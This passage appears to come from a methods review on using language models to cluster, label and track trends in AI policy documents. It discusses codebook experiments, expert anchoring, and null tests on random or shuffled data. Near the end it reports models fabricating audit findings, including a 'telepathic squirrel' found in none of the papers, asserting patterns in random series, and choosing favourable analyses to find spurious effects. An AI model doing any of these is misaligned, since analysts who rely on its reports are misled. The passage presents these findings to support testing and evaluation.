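Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, found a similar mismatch between coherence scores and human judgement in an archive of 16,917 philosophy of science articles. To test whether topics made sense to readers, they showed philosophy students four top words from a topic plus one intruder and asked them to spot the intruder. Top2Vec, another clustering program, had the highest coherence scores (0.72 to 0.80), but students spotted the intruder in its topics least often, 69% of the time. They did best on topics from BERTopic, spotting the intruder 90% of the time, although it had the second-lowest coherence.

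Even a coherent list of keywords can mislead readers about the documents behind it. In *Comparing Human-Perceived Cluster Characteristics through the Lens of CIPHE*, Eklund, Forsman and Drewes showed some people a cluster's keywords and others ten of its documents. The two groups' answers about the cluster's character, such as whether it provoked negative emotion, differed significantly in 31 of 63 comparisons. One cluster contained biographies of women writers. Eight of the 22 people who read the documents mentioned women when naming it. Of the 22 who saw the keywords, only one mentioned women and eight named it "Education". In policy work, the keywords "model, developer, risk, report, audit" could describe either laws that require audits or industry letters that oppose them.

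### Treating clusters as hypotheses

Some work from 2026 treats each cluster as a guess to accept, merge or reject. In *TopicMerge* (2026), a program makes many small clusters, then a language model decides which to merge and writes a new label for each merged cluster.

*Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (Islam, 2026) adds a step for rejecting clusters. GPT-4o summarises the five texts closest to a cluster's centre, then judges whether those texts support the summary. The pipeline discards clusters whose summaries are not supported, merges those with very similar summaries, and labels what remains. On X posts about veganism, this cut 359 clusters to 232. Two experts checked the labels that GPT-4o had given to 500 posts each from X and Bluesky. They judged 78% right on X and 90% on Bluesky, compared with 39% and 42% for BERTopic.

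The check is weak because the model compares the summary with the same five texts it used to write it. These are also the most typical texts in the cluster, so a cluster whose typical texts share a topic would pass even if its other texts covered a mix of topics.

Löwe and Silcock's system has a better check. One model instance drafts the clusters, and another, the auditor, tries to place texts not used in the drafting and records "none" where nothing fits. If a cluster looks weak, a third instance searches for relevant texts and recommends merging, splitting, renaming, adding or removing clusters. The system normally stops once more than 85% of new texts fit somewhere and every cluster has high average confidence. Without being told how many clusters to expect, it found 72 on the banking queries (77 in the answer key) and 16 on the voice-assistant domains (18 in the answer key), but only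 35 of the 121 forums.

Most of the gain came from the first drafts, which were good enough that removing the whole review stage lowered the average ARI by only 0.01. With half the sample behind each draft, the review corrected about seven times as much error in the number of clusters. The review therefore mainly protects against a bad first draft, and it is expensive. At ordinary prices, the main model would have cost $224 to $292 for the seven test collections, compared with about $31 for TopicGPT's.

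None of these systems has had a comparable test on policy documents. Rejecting clusters is particularly risky there, because six documents that don't quite belong together could be noise or the first sign of a new pattern. A monitoring tool should keep its rejected clusters where an analyst can read them.

### What changes between runs

Most clustering methods start from random choices set by a number called the seed, and changing the seed can change the result a good deal. *TriTopic* (2026) reports an ARI of only about 0.72 between runs of standard tools on the same data. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, reran LDA with five more seeds. Overall coherence ranked the candidate numbers of topics in the same order each time, but the top words of matched topics had an average overlap of about 0.34, or roughly five words in common between two lists of ten.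 The paper sensibly notes that its topic labels describe one particular run.

The number of clusters matters at least as much, and a person usually chooses it. In the philosophy test, people found the intruder every time when BERTopic made 10 topics, but only 82% of the time when it made 54. LDA, by contrast, did better with more topics. Prouteau and colleagues therefore advise choosing the number to suit the purpose, with few topics for an overview of an archive and more for a narrow theme.

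Changing the language model can also change the number of topics. When Li and colleagues ran TopicGPT's procedure on the bills, they got 118 topics with LLaMA-2-70B and 317 with the smaller Mistral 7B, compared with 73 in the main study. Löwe and Silcock ran Huang and He's method twice on the same 2,974 voice-assistant requests, with the same model and prompt, and got 172 clusters once and 476 the other time. A trend line built on either run alone would not show this variation.

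Running a tool several times is necessary, but agreement between runs doesn't show that the topics are right. *Repeatability is not recovery* (Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) generated 50 artificial collections from ten known topics and fitted LDA to each one 50 times. The fitted topics were generally more similar to one another than to the true ones. LDA recovered the top words well only when the true topics shared no vocabulary, which is never the case in AI policy. Coherence scores also tended to favour too few topics when the true ones overlapped. Repeated runs also don't show whether the documents fall into real groups. Checking that takes a test on shuffled or random data.

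*Narrative Shift Detection* (2025) reduces instability by training many LDA models and keeping the one most similar to the rest. This makes the topics more stable, but it also tends to remove those that appear in only a few runs, and a weak signal is likely to be among them. It would be better to publish the topics that recur in most runs and give the others to an analyst to read.

A report on topics should explain why the documents were grouped as they were, who chose the number of clusters, and how many documents the tool left out. For each topic, it should give the number of runs that found it and the range of its size, for example "found in 8 of 10 runs, with 11 to 19 documents". If the report's main finding is a new topic, two people should read a sample of its documents mixed with some from neighbouring clusters, and try to pick out the ones on the new topic without seeing the tool's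 labels. Reading 40 documents at five minutes each would take each person under four hours.

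## How labels change what models and analysts see

A category's name can distort both how a model sorts documents and how an analyst reads them. The model may use the name's ordinary meaning instead of the codebook's definition. An analyst who sees a suggested name before reading the documents may find what the name led her to expect. A better model might apply the definition correctly, but it could also make the analyst more willing to accept its suggestions.

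### Models that follow the name

Codebooks often give ordinary words a special meaning. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or cause. CAMEO, a common scheme for coding political events, excludes them from its protest category. A model that relied on its general idea of a protest would label these rallies the same way for both projects, and so would be wrong for at least one.

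In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested whether models use the definitions they receive. Two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, sorted short reports of political violence in Pakistan into a codebook's 12 types. In one version, the researchers replaced the category names with codes such as LABEL_1 and left the definitions alone. In another, they shuffled the names so that each sat above the wrong definition. Neither change should affect a model that follows the definitions, but both models did worse each time. In one comparison, Mistral-7B scored higher when the researchers dropped the definitions and left only the names.

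Individual errors followed the same pattern. The codebook for party manifestos excludes education from its welfare category, but Mistral-7B labelled a sentence supporting more education funding "welfare". It also labelled a news story a rally because the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence, although the event met the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, repeated the swap on all three of Halterman and Keith's collections with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They moved every definition to a different name and counted how often the model's answers matched the new definition and how often they matched the original category.

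| Collection | Model | Matched the new definition | Matched the original category | New definition, if picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest news (8 categories) | Mistral-7B | 10.8% | 55.8% | 12.5% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Violence reports (12 categories) | Mistral-7B | 12.9% | 20.9% | 8.3% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos (49 categories) | Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 30.3% | 2.0% |
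| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 49.5% | 2.0% |

Mistral-7B followed the new definitions about as often as random guessing would. The larger model did better than chance on two collections, but it used the original categories about twice as often as the new definitions. The larger model's figures are rough because they come from 200 documents and one rearrangement, compared with 1,000 documents and ten rearrangements for Mistral-7B.

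The swap is an extreme test. A person who found "riot" defined as a drone strike would probably assume a printing error, so a model that ignores such a definition isn't necessarily bad at following definitions. Real codebooks usually depart from ordinary usage only in borderline cases, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover these smaller changes. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) comes closer to testing them because it includes definitions that are only slightly wrong, such as one that says a statement "entails" another if the second is possibly true, rather than necessarily true. Mishra and colleagues summarise its result as inconsistent adherence.

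These experiments did not include the leading commercial models, which may follow unusual definitions better. But the problem seems to extend beyond small models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the MIT project's "governance failure" category to documents that merely described governance. A team could run the swap on its own codebook and model in an afternoon.

Further training on human-coded documents raises accuracy but doesn't solve the problem. Mishra and colleagues trained two small models on each collection and repeated the swap. Agreement with the original categories rose by 5 to 29 percentage points in all six cases, while agreement with the new definitions rose reliably in only one, by 2 points. The models had learned the old coding habits more thoroughly. A team that trains a classifier and then tightens a definition may therefore see almost no change in its results.

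### Renaming AI as "Super Intelligence"

A government can also change a name while keeping the definition. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence". According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order covers agencies' correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutory texts. In the technology industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order instead uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, arguably including spam filters.

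Suppose agencies publish 1,000 documents about AI each month, and 10 of them discuss systems that could surpass people in nearly every field. After the order, 800 documents use the new name, "super intelligence," and still only 10 discuss such systems. A monitor that counts the term would show a roughly eightyfold increase in attention to superintelligence, although only the name had changed.

Filtering by spelling won't fix the count. The industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word and the order writes it as two capitalised words, but other writers don't keep to this. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes the order as replacing "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and Giella's headline also uses one word.

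Agencies don't use the new name consistently either. Giella found that officials had mostly complied, but the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, calls it an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their descriptions. Adding the results of separate searches for the two terms would count the mixed documents twice, so the monitor should remove duplicates before reporting a total for AI.

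A separate category can then track superintelligence in the ordinary sense. Its definition could read: "The document discusses AI that would surpass the best human minds in nearly every field. Do not use this category merely because a document calls AI 'Super Intelligence'." The Energy Department's announcement would be a good counterexample. A monitor that ignored the word altogether would miss real concern, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's call in the first week of December for a ban on superintelligence.

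Analysts can also compare federal agency documents with documents the order doesn't cover. California's governor told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would not adopt the new term. If mentions of superintelligence rose sharply in federal agency documents but stayed flat in California and Congress, the renaming would be the most likely explanation. A rise in all three would be better evidence of growing concern.

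The meaning may change again. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until about November 28, to draft a legal definition. Dickey notes that existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being. A chart of federal documents should mark September 29 and the date of any new definition, so readers can see which changes in the count coincide with changes in wording.

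### Experts who see the model's topics first

Names can influence people too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's suggestions affected four policy experts, one of whom specialised in India. The experts analysed transcripts of interviews, about an hour each, with eight people who help to shape India's AI policy.

Four experts first listed the topics in four transcripts. GPT-4 had already listed 22 topics and marked the relevant passages. Two of the experts saw this material and two did not. The unaided pair listed 14 and 21 topics and combined them into a list of 27. The pair with GPT-4's suggestions listed 14 and 12 and settled on 12. They mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics and added few of their own.

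All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Eight matched the model's topics exactly and seven overlapped with them in part. The other five were missing from the model's list:

- civil society advocacy
- transportation
- policy institutions
- policing and surveillance
- academia

The unaided pair had considered these topics important, so the final list would probably have lacked them if everyone had started from the model's suggestions. Choi and colleagues attribute the omissions partly to the topics being uncommon. That explanation fits transportation, which made up about 2% of the first-stage material, but not civil society advocacy, which made up 16%.

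The model also labelled several passages "Gender Studies" where the experts thought "Gender Issues" was correct. Someone reading only the model's label would expect material about an academic field.

In the second stage, the experts assigned the 20 agreed topics to paragraphs in four other transcripts. Each expert did one transcript unaided and another starting from the model's assignments. Excluding one expert who was interrupted, they averaged 96 words per minute unaided and 225 with the model's assignments.

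Agreement with the model rose as well. Cohen's kappa between expert and model averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. It increased on every transcript, with the smallest increase from 0.60 to 0.69 and the largest from 0.37 to 0.84. Choi and colleagues conclude that the experts anchored on the suggestions, meaning that the first answer they saw pulled their judgement towards it.

Anchoring is a likely explanation, but the agreement figures don't prove it. A transcript averaged 44 paragraphs, so 20 topics meant 880 yes-or-no decisions, and an unaided expert will overlook some topics that she would accept if someone pointed them out. Suggestions that remind her of those topics would also raise agreement with the model, but they would improve the results. To distinguish anchoring from useful reminders, another expert would have to compare the aided and unaided versions without knowing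 which was which, as Liu and colleagues' verifier did with teachers' messages.

Only one expert coded each transcript under each condition, so there is no measure of how often two unaided experts would agree. If their kappa were also about 0.44, the model would agree with an expert about as well as another expert does. The very small p-value that Choi and colleagues report is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their test treats 176 paragraphs per condition as separate observations when they came from only four people.

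A stronger test would include deliberate mistakes among the suggested topics. If experts kept many wrong topics that unaided colleagues never chose, anchoring would be the only plausible explanation. The same test would help explain why BASS users accepted so many of the topics suggested for congressional bills. The suggestions may have been good, or users may have just gone along with them.

The results from the topic-listing stage are more worrying for monitoring, even with only two experts in each group, because a topic left off the list is missing from every document analysts code afterwards, while a wrong topic on one paragraph is a single error. The experts who saw the suggestions questioned the model's broad labels at first, then grew more comfortable with them. By the end, all four experts across both groups said they would like model recommendations in their work.

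### Which remedies have evidence

Replacing category names with neutral codes stops a model from relying on the names' ordinary meaning, but it also removes useful information when a name fits its definition. Halterman and Keith's models did worse with codes. In Tai and Li's test with Llama-3.3-70B, the "Other" category in the Pakistan codebook scored lower without its name, while scores on statements about EU summits barely changed. Codes are therefore more useful for checking the effect of names than as a default. A team can classify the same 200 documents with names and with codes, then read the ones that change category. For a name as misleading as "Super Intelligence", using a code permanently makes sense.

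Tai and Li have the best evidence that defining labels with clear boundaries helps. The Pakistan codebook required an assassination to be deliberate, but a clarification also allowed the label for any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li limited the label to reports indicating that the attackers had singled out the victim, and gave "Other" its own criteria for inclusion. On 1,045 documents not used in the revision, the F1 score for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54, and the score for riots rose from 0.73 to 0.77 although the riots entry had not changed.

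Some of the gains carried over to another model, Gemma-4-31B. But a different revision, written to fix Gemma's errors on the EU statements, raised Gemma's F1 on credit-sharing by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029. A team should therefore test new wording on the model it will use.

Written definitions also help less when the names are clear. In Mishra and colleagues' tests with the original codebooks, adding definitions to the names raised Llama-3.3-70B's F1 from 0.59 to 0.70 on violence reports but made almost no difference on protest news, where names such as "rally" and "march" are largely self-explanatory. Counterexamples are worth including, but the education sentence shows that a model can fail to apply an explicit exclusion.

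Of the remedies, giving the model labelled examples that match the definitions had the largest effect. For each new document, Mishra and colleagues put the 8 to 20 most similar human-coded texts into the prompt. They then swapped the definitions of two categories, such as protest and rally, and scored Llama-3.3-70B against the new definitions.

| What the prompt contained | Protest news, F1 | Manifestos, F1 | Violence reports, F1 |
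|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar names, examples with old labels | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Neutral codes, examples with old labels | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Familiar names, examples with new labels | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Neutral codes helped, but relabelling the examples helped more on all three collections. But old examples can override a new definition unnoticed. If a monitor's examples of "superintelligence" all predate September 2026, they will all be about superhuman AI, and the monitor may put the Energy Department's awards in the same category because the wording is similar. When the team updates the definition, it also has to add correctly labelled federal documents from after the order.

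An analyst might be less likely to accept the label "external audit" if the tool also offered "embedded evaluation" and "voluntary commitments". The idea is reasonable, but neither *The LLM Effect* nor the codebook experiments tested it. Choi and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since experts given 22 suggested topics still worked mainly by merging and deleting them. Candidates from a single model may also share the same blind spot, so at least one should come from a person who has read the documents but not the model's list.

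The evidence that analysts benefit from reading documents before labels is indirect but fairly good. In Choi and colleagues' study, the unaided pair supplied topics that the model had missed. In Eklund and colleagues' experiment, people who read a cluster's documents noticed that it was about women far more often than people who saw only its keywords. Neither study had the same people read first and see suggestions later, so neither shows how much of the benefit remains once the suggestions appear.

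Analysts don't need to read everything first, which would give up most of the time saved. For a new topic list, one analyst can work from the documents alone while another starts from the model's list, and they can then merge their results. For routine coding, the tool can hide its suggestions on a random fifth of the documents. At the speeds in Choi and colleagues' study, this would take about 54% of the time that unaided coding takes, compared with 43% if the suggestions were always visible. If a topic turns up much more often where analysts saw the suggestions, someone who doesn't know which documents had them should read a sample from each group and judge whether the suggestions helped analysts find real examples or led them to apply the topic where it didn't fit.

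## Tests on random and uninformative data

A language model can report a pattern in data that contain none, and this error is hard to catch by reading the output. A null test checks for it more directly by giving a model data with no pattern and counting how often it reports one. Two experiments have done something close to this, one with numbers and one with short statements about companies and other subjects. Neither used policy documents, so applying their results to monitoring AI governance and industry behaviour is partly inference.

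### Number series without a rule

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, tested whether language models share the human tendency, described by Francis Bacon in 1620, to suppose more order in the world than there is. They prepared 724 number series. Of these, 262 followed a simple rule, such as adding 8 each time, and another 262 followed such a rule except for one number that was off by 1. The other 200 were random, though half of them always increased. Five models received the first five numbers of each series and had to explain the regularity in one sentence.

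This produced 3,620 answers, too many for people to mark consistently, so OpenAI's o3 judged them all. It received the series, how it was generated and the model's answer, then classified the answer as the original rule, another rule that also fitted, wrong, or a statement that the series was random. For the random series, any answer except a wrong explanation counted as acceptable.

The models explained nearly all the simplest series correctly, but they did badly on the 100 fully random series until the researchers changed the prompt to allow "random" as an answer.

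| Model | Acceptable answers, original prompt | Answered "random", original prompt | Acceptable answers, "random" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 5% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 28% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 14% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 17% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Average | 27% | 13% | 78% |

The wrong answers were often easy to disprove. For the series 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, GPT-4.1 answered that the numbers alternate between adding 31 and subtracting 24. This works for the first three numbers, but the fourth would then be 40, not 25. o3 and o4-mini gave other explanations involving tarot, atomic numbers and telephone country codes.

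The 27% average is generous to the models, because a complicated enough rule can fit any five numbers. Ishikawa and colleagues chose five as a compromise, since shorter series are easy to explain and longer ones make randomness more obvious. While testing the judge, they accepted a rule from Gemini for the same series that began with 2 and 33, continued with the squares of 3, 5 and 7, and added 2 to the last square. The rule fits, but it is not a reliable way to predict the sixth number. Only about 13% of the original answers called the series random, so the models proposed some rule for roughly 87% of the random series. That figure is more relevant to monitoring, where an explanation that fits five past events may be just as useless for predicting the next one.

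The judge, o3, was imperfect but probably accurate enough for these conclusions. On 21 answers that the researchers had marked themselves, it gave the same verdict 17 times and disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable only once. The researchers used the same 21 answers to choose o3 over four other candidates, so this agreement slightly overstates its accuracy. Still, an error rate of around 5% couldn't explain a rise from 27% to 78%.

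As judge, o3 rejected 48 of its own 100 answers on the random series. Ishikawa and colleagues take this as evidence that it had asserted patterns it could recognise as wrong. However, the judging prompt stated that the series was random, information o3 did not have when it wrote the answers. A separate call that checks a claimed pattern against the data would probably still catch many errors, but this experiment doesn't show how many it would catch without that hint.

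### Allowing "no pattern" as an answer

The original prompt asked the models to explain "the regularity", which implies that there is one. The new prompt added that they could call the series random if they found no significant regularity. This addition raised Llama 3.3's success rate on random series from 0% to 86%, but didn't help Gemini. Average success on series with a clean rule stayed the same or rose slightly.

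When models had the option to answer "random", they found fitting rules less often on one of the three types of nearly regular series. An example of this type is 4, 8, 11, 16, 22, which would be perfectly regular if the 8 were a 7. On these series, o4-mini's score rose from 64% to 86%, but 59 of those 86 points came from "random" answers, which the scoring accepted. The share of series for which it found a fitting rule therefore fell from 64% to 27%. Across the five models, this share fell from 42% to 32%, and it changed little on the other two nearly regular types.

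A weak signal in AI governance is likely to resemble these nearly regular series, with a real tendency and a few exceptions. A monitoring prompt should allow "no clear trend" as an answer, since "summarise the emerging trends" implies that trends exist, just as "explain the regularity" implies a regularity. A middle option, such as "possible trend, with these exceptions", may also help, though the experiment did not include one.

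All five models date from spring 2025 or earlier. Newer ones would probably do better, especially if they could run code to check a proposed rule. The series are easy to regenerate, so a team could test its own model in a day.

### Two companies with the same record

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares nine models with about 100 people per task, using three tests adapted from psychology. In the company task, each participant read 36 statements about the prospects of two companies and chose one to invest in. The larger company had 24 statements, 16 of them positive, and the smaller had 12, 8 of them positive. Because two-thirds of the statements about each company were positive, the researchers expected an unbiased investor to choose each one about half the time.

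In a similar second task, participants picked a teammate from one of two groups of animals. The larger group was described in 26 statements and the smaller in 13, again with the same share of good behaviour. In the third task, participants read two ambiguous stories and rated how strongly the events in each were connected, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), with 4 meaning uncertain.

| | Chose the smaller company | Chose the smaller animal group | Average connection rating |
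|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 46% | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 4% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 13% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 12% | 6.2 |
| Llama-8B | 48% | 17% | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37% | 28% | 4.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66% | 11% | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30% | 32% | 4.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 23% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Average of the models | 31% | 15% | 5.4 |

On the company task, GPT-5.2, Llama-8B and Gemma did no worse than people, and the DeepSeek model did about as well as people. People also leaned towards the larger company. Gemma showed a 66% preference for the smaller one. Under the researchers' test, this is not an illusion, but it is still a bias because the companies' records were equal. On the animal task, every model favoured the larger group more than people did.

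Choosing the larger company can be rational, because more evidence makes a good record more certain. Suppose an investor starts with no opinion, represented by adding one imaginary good statement and one imaginary bad one to each company's record. She would estimate the share of good news at 17/26, or 65%, for the larger company and 9/14, or 64%, for the smaller. She could reasonably choose the larger company every time, so a forced choice can turn a one-point difference into a lopsided result. The researchers also excluded answers that didn't choose a company, so a model could not get credit for correctly answering that the two were equally good.

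Their control tests partly address this objection. In one, they gave four of the models equal numbers of statements for the two companies or groups, which shows how much of the preference came from the number of statements.

| Chose the originally smaller option | Companies, 24 against 12 | Companies, 12 each | Animals, 26 against 13 | Animals, 13 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21% | 43% | 5% | 37% |
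| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 43% | 12% | 41% |
| Llama-8B | 48% | 64% | 17% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30% | 46% | 32% | 48% |

The number of statements made no difference to GPT-5.2 on companies but a large difference on animals. Llama-8B looked unbiased on companies only because the extra statements cancelled out the preference it showed for the smaller company when both had the same number. Each figure could be off by about ten points, so the 16-point gaps are less certain than the larger ones.

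In another control, the larger option had a slightly worse record than the smaller one, but the four models still chose the larger option more often in seven of eight cases. My imaginary investor would have chosen the smaller option, so this control is better evidence of a mistake than the original task.

The stories in the third task are closer to what an analyst of industry behaviour might read. In one, the families of three construction company owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and later all three companies raise their prices. GPT-5.2's average rating for the two stories was 6.2, compared with 4.3 for people. When the researchers added direct proof of a connection, its rating rose only to 7.0, so it treated a suggestive coincidence almost like a proven link. Its rating did fall to 2.6 when the timing made a connection unlikely. Scores well above 4 aren't absurd for the price story,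 which would interest a competition regulator, so the gap between models and people is more informative than the distance from 4.

### The effect of a cautionary prompt

Mai and colleagues also tested reminders against these errors, but only on three small open models.

| | Smaller company, before and after | Smaller animal group, before and after | Connection rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
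| Llama-8B | 48% → 50% | 17% → 25% | 5.9 → 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37% → 52% | 28% → 50% | 4.1 → 3.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66% → 60% | 11% → 24% | 5.1 → 3.8 |

The reminder for the first two tasks was to label each statement, calculate the share of positive ones and ignore the totals, with a worked example in which the two shares were equal. This almost gives the models the answer, and in the company task only the DeepSeek model had a clear preference for the larger company that needed correcting. The reminder for the stories was more general, to give alternative explanations and evidence on both sides and to acknowledge uncertainty, so it could be used in a monitoring prompt almost unchanged. Asking models to think step by step helped less. With that instruction, the three GPT models tested still chose the smaller company 16 points less often than people did.

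### When one company has more documents

A monitoring archive rarely holds equal numbers of documents about each company or country. If a tool has 24 documents about one AI developer and 12 about another, it might describe the first as more responsible even if both kept two-thirds of their promises. This is an inference from the company task, in which Mai and colleagues used single-sentence statements and asked for an investment choice, not a judgement about safety or compliance.

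The inference that a country with more documents will look more active is weaker still, because more documents sometimes reflect more activity. They can also reflect a larger press office or a biased choice of sources, as with the mostly American archive used for the MIT project's scores.

Two precautions take little effort. The tool can have the model classify each document separately and use ordinary code to calculate the shares, so that the model never estimates them from all the text at once. An analyst can also repeat the comparison several times, each time using a random sample of the larger set that matches the smaller set in size. If the ranking changes, the original ranking depended on the number of documents in each set.

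### Shuffled data and shallow groups

Shuffling real data is a more realistic null test than inventing random data, because it keeps everything about the data except the relationship in question. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) used 11 tables, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. They shuffled every column separately, which destroys any relationship between columns. GPT-5.2-Codex then analysed the real and shuffled versions of each table 100 times each, answering on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

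The team accepted a "yes" only if the average answer on the real data was reliably above 50 and the answers on real and shuffled data overlapped little. Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. Answers on the remaining dataset, about Californian schools, averaged 55.8 but overlapped too much with those on shuffled data. However, a single run could produce a "yes" on any of the 11 datasets. When the model found relationships in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

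A second instance of the model reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a rerun would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a correlation with the actual results of only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, so asking the model how sure it is doesn't replace the test. Five runs gave a stable verdict for most datasets, but the three hardest needed far more.

*Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) applies a similar method to text. It first tests whether a model can tell which of two groups a document came from better than it can when the group labels are shuffled. The model then uses some of the documents to propose themes that distinguish the groups, and a person scores the rest on those themes without knowing which group each came from. In a trial on academic abstracts, the themes captured almost all of the differences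 that the model could detect. The method could also compare policy documents from before and after a date, but it assumes that documents are independent, and policy documents often contain text copied from one another.

For clusters, the closest evidence comes from research on the internal activity of language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a tool that finds recurring features in this activity. A language model described the text that triggered each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description identified other examples. Among the larger networks, features from those with random parameters often scored about as well as features from trained ones. Features from pure noise scored near chance.

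The random networks had learned nothing, but they still preserved differences between words, so many of their features responded to just one or a few words. A label can therefore accurately describe a group that reflects only shared vocabulary.

A monitoring team can test its labelling step by mixing, say, 50 random groups of documents, each the size of a typical cluster, with 50 real clusters. The model would name the common topic of each or answer "none". If the model names a specific topic for 30 of the random groups, its ability to name a real cluster is weak evidence that the cluster means anything. Some random groups will share a broad topic such as "AI regulation" by chance, so the team should count only labels narrower than the archive's own subject.

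### A null test for a policy monitor

None of these studies shuffled the dates of policy documents, but their methods are easy to adapt, for example to test a monitor that reports each quarter which themes are rising.

1. Merge documents about the same event, so that four articles about one White House meeting count once.
2. Write a short summary of each event without dates or names that reveal them. Otherwise, a model that knows when the EU's AI Act passed could work out the original order.
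3. Fix the prompt, themes and period in advance, and allow "no clear trend" as an answer.
4. Make 100 shuffled copies by dealing the dates out at random among the events. Each month keeps its number of events but gets a random mixture of themes.
5. Run the prompt once on each shuffled copy and 100 times on the real data, and compare how often the model reports a trend.

Each of the 100 copies needs its own shuffle, because any single shuffle may contain a rise by chance. The repeated runs on the real data show whether the reported trend is stable. This design tests whether some themes are growing relative to others. Testing whether overall activity is rising requires scattering the events uniformly at random over the months instead.

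Suppose the model reports a given theme as rising in 90 of the 100 real runs and 60 of the 100 shuffled ones. The 90 alone overstates the model's reliability, because the model also reports the trend most of the time when it isn't there. If one theme in five is rising and the model detects 90% of those, a 60% false alarm rate means about 27% of its reported trends would be real (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48)). With a false alarm rate of 5%, the figure would be about 82%.

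If a monitor tracks 24 themes, as in the MIT risk list, and each has a 5% false-trend rate, the chance of at least one false trend per report is about 71%, assuming the errors are independent. The team should therefore count how many trends the whole report contains on shuffled data. Fixing the analysis in advance also helps limit false positives. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven models each analysed 240 experiments in which the treatment had no effect. They reported an effect in 9.6 to 12.5% of cases when they could try ten analyses on the same data, and in 5.4 to 7.9% when they had to fix each analysis before seeing the next batch of data. The expected rate was 5%.

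A monitor that always outputs "no clear trend" would pass the shuffling test, so the team also needs to add artificial trends to the data. It can move events about one theme towards the end of the period until the theme's monthly share doubles, and see how often the monitor detects the change. Repeating this with smaller increases shows how weak a trend the monitor can detect.

Models can also be tested on documents written before a pattern could have appeared. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, to test models that look for AI-written reviews. If a model finds many, it is almost certainly wrong. A team could also ask a model to find responses to the EU's AI Act in documents from 2018, before the Commission had proposed the Act, and count every match as an error.

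The monitor should also quote a passage for each event it cites, so that a program can check that the words appear in the source. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find 144 errors that they had planted in 48 academic papers, supplied in batches of eight. The model found 4 and invented others in the same style, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the papers. It had to fetch the papers from web links, so it may never have read some of them, but a text search would have exposed the inventions either way.

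Shuffling dates can catch only patterns that the model invents at the reporting stage. The jump in "super intelligence" after the September renaming is in the documents and will disappear when the team shuffles the dates, so the monitor will pass the test. A monitor can also pass when a classifier makes more mistakes on newer documents than on older ones.

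## How classification errors create false trends

A model can classify more than 90% of documents correctly in every period and still give the wrong answer about whether something is growing. This happens when its mistakes change over time, because a chart of its labels then shows changes in the mistakes as well as changes in the documents.

### A rise caused by a model update

The share of documents that a tool flags depends on three quantities:

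Observed share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

The first product covers the relevant documents the model finds, and the second covers the irrelevant ones it flags by mistake. Suppose the model tracks calls for outside assessment of AI developers, and 5% of the documents contain such a call in both spring and autumn. Its recall stays at 90%, but a summer update raises its false positive rate from 2% to 6%.

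Spring: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4%

Autumn: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 10.2%

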